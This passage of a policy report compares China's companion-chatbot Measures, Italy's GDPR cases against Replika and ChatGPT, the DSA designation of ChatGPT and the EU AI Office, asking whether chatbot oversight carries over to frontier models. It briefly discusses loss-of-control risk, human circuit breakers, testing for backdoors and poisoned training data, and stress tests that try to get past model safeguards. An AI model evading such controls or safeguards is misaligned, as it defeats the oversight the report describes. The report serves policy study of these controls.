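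The report covers the company's safeguards, training data, handling of users in crisis, user numbers and ages, time spent on the service, protection of minors and elderly people, complaints, and fixes for serious problems. Article 23 gives officials no sample sizes or pass marks for judging the report, unlike the 2024 chatbot tests, and it does not require companies to report what the underlying model can do.

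Article 26 reuses the existing registry by referring companies to the filing procedure in the 2021 recommendation algorithm rule. The filing duty in that rule covers only services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. Jia and Long concluded from the draft that companies covered by both rules would have to meet both sets of duties, and Latham & Watkins stresses that the Measures supplement the older rules without replacing them. A company that launches a companion on its own new model may therefore have to complete an algorithm filing, a large-model filing and a companion assessment, with overlapping questions about training data.

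On-site inspection is the most useful new power, because it could let officials check a company's report against its records. It appears in Article 27 after a description of companies that failed to do a proper assessment, so officials may reserve it for those companies. The change from "should" to "may" also lets a provincial office choose never to inspect anyone. The annual written review is compulsory and creates a steady workload that could justify hiring specialists.

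The sandbox's role is less clear. Article 28 encourages companies to connect their services to a platform for technical innovation and security testing, under the guidance of the CAC and other departments, but does not require them to use it or to give officials the results. If the CAC did build a platform where companies tested live systems, it could also run other tests there.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000. If a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm, the fine is RMB 100,000 to 200,000, or about US$15,000 to 30,000. MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the companion apps Xingye and Talkie, had revenue of about US$79 million in 2025, which means it took in the equivalent of the maximum fine in under four hours on average. Companies have more reason to fear being ordered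 to stop a service or having their apps removed from app stores.

### Enforcement since July

The rules had their largest effect before they applied to anyone. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, three of China's leading chatbots, all withdrew the feature that let users talk to custom characters. Yuanbao closed it on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen set 15 July as their closing date. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), a Beijing News report, found that the section was gone from Doubao's app by the evening of 15 July. Users lost the partners and copies of dead relatives they had created. *“擦边”，一夜终结* (China Newsweek, 2026) described a woman who had cloned her boyfriend's voice after he died in a car accident in June. Four days after she finished the character, she learned that Doubao would delete it.

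The three companies also closed characters that had nothing to do with companionship, although the Measures do not cover tools. *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) gives Zhang Linghan's explanation to the Southern Metropolis Daily. Zhang, who directs the Institute of AI Law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said platforms closed off user-made characters altogether because there were too many to check one by one, and even a research tool might start remembering users' feelings and become a companion. An essay by Wang Zhiyuan, republished as Huxiu's *AI伴侣监管新规生效* (2026), puts more weight on money. MiniMax earned about US$5 from each paying user of its companion apps, against US$56 for its Hailuo AI tool, and Doubao's user numbers hardly moved after the characters disappeared, so the companies had too little to gain to justify paying for an assessment.

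By leaving the companion business, at least in their main apps, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent left the new assessment system. This is awkward for carry-over to frontier oversight, because they also develop some of China's most capable models and are the companies a future frontier regulator would most want to learn about. ByteDance still has a separate companion app, Maoxiang, but Tencent and Alibaba no longer need to tell a provincial office how the characters in Yuanbao and Qwen affect users.

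Smaller apps stayed, and journalists found many of the violations. In April and May, reporters from the Southern Metropolis Daily tested EchoMe, Zhumengdao and another companion app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji. They could skip the minors' mode with one tap, and they found sexualized characters that the companies had supplied. On 28 May the cyberspace office of Yuhang district in Hangzhou said it had pressed EchoMe to withdraw its app and fix it. The app was still absent from stores in late July. MoMood, another companion app, suspended its service on 21 May to make changes. A commentator in the Southern Metropolis Daily wrote that a campaign by the Shanghai cyberspace office had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules by 21 July.

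On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign on child protection. Peng (2026) reports in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* that its first phase targeted AI characters that produce suggestive content. The second phase includes checks on how easily children can enter and leave the minors' mode. The campaign uses a familiar method in Chinese internet regulation, in which central officials name a problem and local offices look for examples to remove. When reporters checked Miaowu Xiaoshouji again after the Measures took effect, it still listed sexualized characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

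A month later the results were mixed. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026), in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, reports that EVE and MoMood asked adults for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact, and that some apps kept minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But *AI陪伴新规满月* (Beijing News, 2026) describes a ninth-grader with four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as adult. Her adult accounts showed mostly romantic storylines, while her minor's account showed stories about friendship. None of these reports mentions a fine.

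### Measuring emotional interaction

To enforce the Measures consistently, officials must decide when a conversation becomes "emotional." In China, technical standards usually settle such questions, as TC260's chatbot tests did for the 2023 measures. The CAC had the technical standard ready when it issued its regulation on labeling AI-generated content, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. TC260 called for submissions on a companion standard while the Measures were still a draft.

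Singer and Sheehan describe a detailed proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member. Hong's test has three criteria:

1. The system can recognize emotions, and this capability is switched on.
2. What it recognizes affects its answers.
3. It shows a "structured empathetic style."

A conversation that meets at least two of the three counts as emotional interaction.

The test depends on what a system does, whatever its maker calls it. A general chatbot that notices a user's grief and adjusts its answers would fall under the rules during that conversation. A "virtual girlfriend" with scripted replies and no emotion recognition would meet one criterion at most, which seems wrong, since people can become attached to scripts. A customer-service bot that detects anger and switches to a gentler script would meet the first two criteria, even if it talks to each customer for only a few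 minutes. Hong wrote the test for the draft, and none of its three criteria measures time, but the final text requires continuing interaction.

It may also be hard to apply to large language models. They infer a user's mood while processing the message, so an inspector may find no separate function for recognizing emotion. The inspector could instead send the same request in a calm tone and then a desperate one, and compare the answers. This would test the model's behavior, much as a dangerous-capability test does, so Hong's proposal may offer a concept that regulators could reuse for frontier models. Chinese regulators have otherwise decided whom to regulate by asking whether a service could influence public opinion, which nobody measures by testing a model.

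The Measures took effect without clear numerical thresholds for when a service induces addiction or when a user's emotional state requires a human to step in, which Zhang Linghan considered their greatest difficulty. That day, Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the Economic Information Daily that officials still had to refine supervision and develop supporting standards (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). Dong and Wang (2026), writing in the social science journal of Sun Yat-sen University, think the definitions also need work. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. If "indirect" included the companies that supply the models, companion regulation would come closer to covering frontier developers.

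### From companions to agents

The Chinese word for agent, 智能体, covers two products. On Doubao and Qwen it meant a character with a name, a voice and a personality. Engineers use it for software that plans a task, uses tools and acts on its own. Zhang Linghan explained that the Measures never covered software for looking things up or writing documents, and that continuing emotional interaction distinguishes the products they do cover. An autonomous agent that books flights, writes code or probes a network is a work assistant under Article 2, so the companion rules do not apply to it. The July closures, reported as the end of "agents," therefore had almost nothing to do with the systems that raise concerns about loss of control.

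China is addressing those systems in other ways. TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents in the spring of 2026, after the cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings about the agent OpenClaw. According to Concordia AI, the report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The standards would cover testing agents, connecting them securely and classifying their uses. Most of the report is about everyday failures such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene in a running system, which make sense partly as protection against losing control.

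In May 2026 the authorities followed with opinions on AI agents. In Chinese administrative practice, "opinions" are policy guidance. They can set priorities for ministries and standards bodies, but they do not bind companies as the Measures do.

Companion and agent regulation therefore overlap in the people who write the standards. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, and its 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards. The same committee wrote the chatbot tests, sought a companion standard and is preparing the agent standards. Its members will take what they learn about one subject to the next, though skill at spotting emotional dependence will not help them much with agent failures such as deleting the wrong database.

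### Dangerous capabilities in official documents

China addresses severe AI risks most clearly in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that TC260 has revised every September since 2024. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) notes that the second version refined the risk categories and introduced graded levels of risk. That version graded AI systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them, listed loss of control as a risk, and recommended "circuit breakers" under human authority. Singer and Sheehan observe that it also covered addiction to human-like AI, and that the companion rules acted on that concern. The framework thus covered both companion risks and loss of control, but only the companion risks led to binding rules within a year.

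TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. According to the CAC's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, including the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Center. The framework's preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that AI shows signs of improving itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. Unlike the companion rules, the framework has guidelines for the research and development of models. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

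A frontier regulator could use much of this text, but it would still need people to run the tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support center, told state television that China urgently needed routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (CCTV News, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. The chatbot filing process already works roughly this way, so the companion and frontier tracks may end up with the same division of labor even if they test for different things.

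The industry ministry is building its own AI safety benchmark. On 13 July 2026, a research center under the ministry invited companies and experts to help develop it, the South China Morning Post reported (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The center said existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will rate generative AI on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its methods include automated stress tests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which the 2024 chatbot tests lacked.

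But the benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's chatbot requirements, so the center has probably adopted TC260's list. That would be real carry-over, since a second ministry would be using a list that the first regulator drew up for chatbots. The list's weakness would carry over too, because help with a biological weapon is not among the 31 risks.

China also added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives future rules a basis in national legislation but contains no tests, thresholds or reporting duties.

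### Could China simply add capability tests?

Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who writes about AI in China, thinks China has already built most of what it needs to review frontier models before release. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), Hogue-Spears considers what will happen when a Chinese developer builds a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks becomes a matter of national security. The US government had to improvise its response to such models in June 2026. Hogue-Spears argues that China could instead use the filing system it has run for chatbots since 2023, and that extending the system's assessment from content to capability "requires no new legal theory," only standards for what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must submit.

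Three additions would do it:

- Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities.
- They would face tighter checks whenever they retrained a model or connected it to new tools.
- The registration would carry conditions on who may use the model.

Hogue-Spears expects China to begin with controlled tests by government agencies and trusted institutions, followed by monitored online access with real-name registration and logging, and perhaps later a reduced version for consumers. Companies can prepare for a process like this because they know the requirements in advance. Baidu released its Ernie Bot 16 days after the 2023 measures took effect.

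For services offered to the public, the legal part of the argument holds up well. The 2023 measures require a security assessment without specifying what it must cover, and TC260 filled in the details in 2024 without any new regulation. It could add a test for cyberattack skills in the same way. The companion rules strengthen the argument in some respects. They require a fresh assessment after major technical changes, which is close to the second addition. The list of assessment topics ends with an open category, and the CAC can create new triggers. The companies have also started to check identities and keep logs, which a monitored release would require.

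The companion apps, however, show that users can get around access conditions. If a ninth-grader can hold three adult accounts in the middle of a national campaign, a criminal group could probably use borrowed identities to get access to a restricted model. Access conditions for a dangerous model would need much stronger checks than companies use for companion apps.

The more serious problem is that the rules leave out models used only in-house. Hogue-Spears acknowledges that the 2023 measures regulate the service and leave out research and internal tools, but gives this limit little weight. The companion rules have the same limit as Article 2 of those measures, and according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft already left out in-house use and products for users abroad. A test at public release comes too late if, while the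 developer is still using a powerful model only in-house, an employee misuses it, a foreign intelligence service steals it, or the model causes damage on the company's own network.

The limit even affects the kind of release that Hogue-Spears expects. A developer that gave its model only to a few vetted institutions could argue that it was not serving the public, so the safest way to release a dangerous model might also exempt it from filing. The CAC could answer that an institution's customers are members of the public, but that would not cover a bank using the model to test its own defenses.

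Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar problem. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but the filing system is designed for companies that run a service. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no provider, and officials cannot recall the file. Hogue-Spears calls open release the hardest decision, partly because open weights are China's most successful way of spreading its technology abroad.

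The 2023 measures require an assessment for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society. A popular chatbot of modest ability clearly qualifies, while a highly capable coding model with few users may not. Changing this criterion would require amending the measures or interpreting "social mobilization" broadly enough to include an agent's ability to shut down a power grid. Chinese regulators have interpreted their powers broadly before, so the second option is plausible, but it would be a weak basis for blocking the release of a company's most valuable product.

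Some Chinese rules cover unreleased models, but they did not grow out of chatbot regulation. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review projects before they start, and some high-risk projects also need approval from a second group of experts. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this review as the foundation for the companion rules and the rules on humanoid robots and digital humans. The review is the closest thing China has to a check during development. However, the committees usually belong to the institutions whose work they review, and the experts may know more about research ethics than about cyberattacks.

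Hogue-Spears reports that in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The ministry has therefore reached models before release, which the CAC's filing system cannot do. But its concern was losing a strategic asset to foreigners, so it might not ask whether the models are safe to use in China.

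A national AI law could close the gap by covering development as well as public services. Chinese scholars have written three model laws. The most recent, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. According to Concordia AI, its high-risk category includes systems that may create systemic risk through their capacity for social mobilization, automated decisions or spread across borders. The registry already used the phrase "social mobilization", and here it is part of a definition that could cover a frontier model. But in the same month two articles in state media opposed a unified AI law, one arguing that conditions were not ripe and the other that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

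## Replika in Italy and ChatGPT under the EU's platform law

European regulators began supervising chatbots under privacy and platform laws. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, to Replika and then to ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, later brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms. Neither law mentions companion chatbots or frontier models, so officials had to fit each product into an existing category.

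### Italy's case against Replika

Replika, an app made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets users create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. After press reports about the app, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 2 February 2023 its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred Luka from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Because a chatbot must process a message to answer it, the order effectively banned Replika in Italy, and Luka blocked the app and its website there.

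In June the Garante suspended the order on six conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, stop rejected minors from entering a new birth date, and make it easy for people to see, correct or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. The Garante got these plans, which covered the chatbot's behavior as well as its paperwork, because Luka wanted to reopen in Italy.

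The Garante also used its power to demand information, sending Luka questions in April 2023 about how Replika worked. Luka's answers were fairly detailed. It collected users' reactions to messages (such as "love," "funny" and "meaningless"), their ratings of conversations, and short snippets for context. It said it removed names and other identifiers, shuffled the snippets, and used the data to fine-tune the language model and build filters. Luka's tuning of its model on what users liked would have mattered to an official worried about emotional dependence, but the Garante mainly wanted to know whether Luka had a lawful reason to use the data.

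The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had not met this requirement. Luka's privacy policy at the time of the ban mentioned legal bases only in general terms and gave none for developing the model. Luka later produced an assessment that relied on its "legitimate interest," but the document was undated and unsigned, so it could not prove that Luka had identified a legal basis in time. The Garante also faulted the policy for being only in English and for not stating how long data would be stored.

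The other violation concerned age checks. Replika had asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who said they were children. The Garante addressed age checks indirectly, through the GDPR's principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs. Since Luka offered Replika only to adults, any data it took from a child was more than it needed. The Garante dropped a separate claim that Luka lacked valid consent for children's data, because a service that excludes children does not need a legal basis for serving them.

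Before issuing its decision, the Garante tested the age gate Luka had added. Users could change their birth date after registering without any check, and they could get around the 24-hour lockout with a private browser window and a made-up email address. The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the gate and the privacy policy, and 60 days to report what it had done. In May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine, which Luka challenged in court.

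The Garante examined the model's training in a separate inquiry, asking Luka about its risk assessments, its safeguards during development and training, the kinds of personal data it used, and whether it had anonymized that data. These questions cover the developer's work before release, which China's chatbot rules don't cover when a company uses a model only in-house. But they concern personal data, so Luka could answer all of them without revealing whether its model could help someone write malware.

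### The ChatGPT fine and the Rome court

The Garante imposed an emergency ban on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, eight weeks after its emergency ban on Replika. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a bug on 20 March. The authority conditionally suspended the ban in April. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. A privacy regulator had thus changed, at least slightly, how OpenAI could train its models.

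In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, had no adequate age checks, had been unclear with users, and had not run a campaign the Garante had ordered earlier. The finding that mattered most for frontier oversight concerned the models themselves: OpenAI had started using people's data to train the models behind ChatGPT without first showing a legal basis for doing so.

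On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision, including these findings, because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company with a main or only establishment in the EU answers for cross-border matters to the data protection authority of the country where that establishment is. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.

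The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date because the one-stop shop applied only to continuing ones. It had already sent its files on the continuing violations to the Irish authority. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision. The court also noted that other national authorities had handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

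The judge therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, as legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed in a commentary reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The case did not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training.

Luka had tried the same defense, claiming an establishment in the Netherlands, but it gave no company name, address or registration, so the Garante kept the case. The two cases suggest that a national privacy authority can punish a small foreign app but may lose jurisdiction over a large developer once that developer opens a European office. The court listed emergency measures among the exceptions, so Italy could perhaps still block a frontier company's chatbot for a time. But a long investigation, through which officials learn how a developer works, would fall to the Irish regulator.

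### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA avoids this problem for the largest services by making the Commission mainly responsible for them. It applies extra duties to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million users in October 2025, and the Commission hoped to decide on ChatGPT's status in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The decision came on 31 August 2026, when ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to receive the label, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported.

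The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) classifies ChatGPT as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts, including by searching the web. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), takes this to mean that a service's functions matter more than its label, and that other assistants with live web search could be designated next.

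But it is unclear whether the category covers much of ChatGPT. OpenAI's latest user figure, 159.1 million, counts only people who use the search function, and many conversations don't use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They see two ways the DSA could still apply beyond search. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems," and the chat function may be one. Even if it isn't, they argue, the design of the model affects how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, so an assessment of search would still have to examine the model.

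In its announcement, the Commission claims powers to investigate the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system," which supports a broad reading. But its list of designated services still marked the full decision as unavailable on 6 November 2026. Until the decision is published, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether officials regard the model as a related system.

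The user threshold also determines which companies the Commission learns about. Replika and Character.AI, companion apps that set off much of the concern about chatbots, are not among the 28 designated services, so the DSA's strictest tier does not cover them. Anthropic's Claude is not designated either, though Anthropic develops some of the most capable models. Google Search is designated, and researchers are already using the DSA to study its AI-written overviews, but Google's Gemini chatbot is not designated separately.

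### What designation requires

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content or harms minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. A harmful emotional attachment to ChatGPT fits easily under well-being. A model's help with a cyberattack could fit under public security, but a model that escapes human control does not clearly fit any category.

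A company must also assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains. This is the part of the DSA most like a safety check before release. If OpenAI put a much more capable model into ChatGPT, the Commission could argue that the duty applied. However, OpenAI would do the assessment itself, and the duty does not prescribe a test of dangerous capabilities. The duty would not cover a model that OpenAI used only in-house.

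Independent private firms, paid by OpenAI, must audit its compliance every year. Their reports could give officials a regular record of how OpenAI manages risk, so the Commission would not have to do all the checking itself. But auditors need not test the model to review whether OpenAI handled its listed risks properly.

Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks or judge whether the company's safeguards work. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, can collect data that is publicly accessible on the service. The process has been slow so far. By the end of 2025 the German regulator had received eight applications for vetted access, and the applicants had withdrawn six, PPC Land reports. Outsiders can also see much less on ChatGPT than on a social network, because its conversations are private.

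The Commission's own powers are stronger. Under the DSA it can demand documents, enter a provider's premises, and order access to databases and algorithms, along with an explanation of how they work. In January 2025 it ordered the social network X to preserve documents, sent it a binding request for information, and asked for access to its programming interfaces, which let officials query a system directly. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches.

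X is also the first real test of these powers on generative AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, partly over manipulated sexually explicit images. Because this kind of harm can originate in the model, investigators have a reason to examine the model as well as X's filters. The Commission had listed no findings on Grok by early November.

A case against ChatGPT could take as long. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, and fined it €200 million in May 2026. At that speed, a first decision against OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028. By then, OpenAI would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times.

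### Which tools reach the model

| Tool | What it reaches | Use on chatbots by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR emergency order | The service, in one country | Replika and ChatGPT, 2023 |
| GDPR information request | The service and the data used for training | Replika and ChatGPT |
| GDPR compliance order | For Replika, the privacy policy and age gate | Replika, 2025 |
| DSA risk assessment | The service and related systems, perhaps including the model | ChatGPT's duty begins by January 2027 |
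| DSA audit | The company's compliance with its DSA duties | None due yet for ChatGPT |
| DSA researcher access | Public data, and internal data on request | ChatGPT's duty begins by January 2027 |
| DSA inspection and access to algorithms | Premises, databases and algorithms, so possibly the model | No inspection of a chatbot announced |

The GDPR applies to the model through its training data, while the DSA covers the risks of the service built on it. Neither law gives officials a reason to measure what a model can do in general. The DSA is more useful for frontier oversight because its access powers are broad. An official who is allowed to query ChatGPT to see how it treats a suicidal teenager would have the technical means to ask other questions. However, the Commission must tie each demand to a suspected breach of the DSA or to monitoring compliance with it, which would limit those questions.

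### The fee and the people it pays for

Designation also raises money for supervision, because the DSA lets the Commission charge designated companies an annual fee. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged €58.2 million to cover 2025, and that each provider's fee was capped at 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous year. A company with no profit therefore owes nothing, so if OpenAI makes a loss, supervising ChatGPT will add to the Commission's workload but not to its budget.

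The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of supervision in 2025 at €42.56 million. That was well under the amount charged, partly because the Commission hired later than planned. The fee paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, two thirds of them contract agents, who are temporary employees. The Commission recruited 80 people that year across its DSA work, including lawyers, data scientists and technology specialists. It also bought forensic equipment and data rooms and sent large platforms more than 80 requests for information.

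The Commission's specialist team for algorithms is the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), part of its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. ECAT gives technical and scientific support to investigations, which can include studying how a recommender system chooses what people see. It received €1 million from the fee in 2025, while the EU's intellectual property office received €5 million for advice on counterfeits and other infringements. These figures leave out technical staff elsewhere in the Commission, but they suggest that algorithm testing was still a small part of DSA enforcement.

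According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The General Court provisionally kept the fees in force so the Commission could correct the procedure without losing the money.

### What has passed to the AI Office

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is the obvious place to use this experience. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the directorate-general that leads DSA enforcement, and a 2026 amendment to the AI Act links its work to very large platforms. The Garante, a national authority, has no such connection. The AI Office could reuse questions from the Garante's Replika and ChatGPT cases, but it would gain no staff or budget from them.

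The clearest transfer from platform regulation to frontier AI oversight is in methods. In 2026 the journal *Science* published a paper on how to keep AI risk evaluations proportionate. According to a European Commission notice, its co-writers included nine people from the AI Office and two from the Joint Research Centre, David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez. AI Watch, a Commission website, describes Gómez as a team leader in the centre's Algorithmic Transparency Unit. People who study platform algorithms are therefore working directly with people who evaluate frontier models. They wrote the paper in a personal capacity, though, and it does not commit the AI Office to their approach.

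The Joint Research Centre has also done more formal work for the AI Act. In October 2025 it published a collection of outside studies on how to assess general-purpose models by their computing power, capabilities, behavior, reach and risks (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The AI Office also names ECAT among the bodies it works with. Much of this expertise probably came from the centre's wider AI research, some of it older than any chatbot case, so the DSA should not get credit for all of it.

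Staff and money have moved less. The AI Office recruits its own technical staff, and a July 2026 job notice described designing the office's own tools, methods and evaluation framework (EU AI Office, 2026). The office had about 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. The two teams are similar in size, but the platform fee may pay only for DSA supervision, and the Commission counts only the hours staff spend on it. If a data scientist spent half the week testing frontier models, another budget would have to pay for that half.

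Findings have had little time to reach the AI Office. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the DSA is not due until January 2027, and the Grok investigation is still open. If either produces evidence about a model's behavior, the AI Office could learn something useful without hiring anyone, provided that the Commission staff who enforce the DSA are allowed to share it.

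## The EU AI Office

The European Commission founded the AI Office on 24 January 2024, before the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act, according to CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. The Office's main task was to oversee general-purpose AI models. Legislators gave it sole charge of the best-known chatbots only in 2026. The EU therefore set up a frontier regulator first and added consumer products to its work later, the reverse of the order that carry-over predicts.

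The legal research group LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that the AI Act originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and that lawmakers added a section on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But ChatGPT only gave lawmakers a reason to write these rules, and no chatbot regulator supplied the AI Office's staff or powers.

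### Who supervises what

The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It also prepares guidelines and codes of practice, which explain how the Commission expects companies to comply. Because the Office is a department of the Commission, its staff exercise powers that the Act formally gives to the Commission.

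The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It advises the Commission and adopts recommendations, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model.

The Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and they serve renewable 24-month terms. Besides giving advice, the panel can alert the Office about a model by a simple majority vote. The Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or put it in the systemic-risk category, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. European Union rules also let national authorities call on these experts, so a country can get help even if it has no model testers of its own.

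National authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, including most companion apps. Many countries were slow to set these authorities up. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it reminded governments that they still had to designate the authorities properly and give them enough resources, and said that effective enforcement depends on this (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, covers the AI systems those institutions use.

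### Chatbot rules and model duties

The AI Act regulates chatbots lightly. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and label deepfakes. The article does not address emotional dependence, and a companion app can comply by showing a single notice.

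Article 5 is more relevant to companion chatbots. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behavior, and systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that pressured a lonely teenager into spending money could fall under either ban if officials showed that it met this test. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on models.

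A 2026 amendment to Article 5 added two bans, effective 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a company did not intend its system to do this, it breaks the law if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Companies are also expected to fix ways of getting around these safeguards.

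Enforcing these bans requires officials to judge whether a model's safeguards hold up when users try to defeat them. That experience could help with frontier oversight, where evaluators make much the same judgment about models that might help someone build a weapon. The standard of proof would have to differ, however, because safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of illegal images might still be too weak to stop a model from giving instructions for making a pathogen.

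The duties on general-purpose models are separate from the chatbot rules and have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

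The chatbot rules and the model duties both deal with manipulation. The European Commission lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that model providers must address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could study manipulation in a chatbot under Article 5 and in its model under Article 55. They could use many of the same tests for both, although the chatbot case would concern harm to particular users and the model case would concern harm on a large scale.

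### Powers over models

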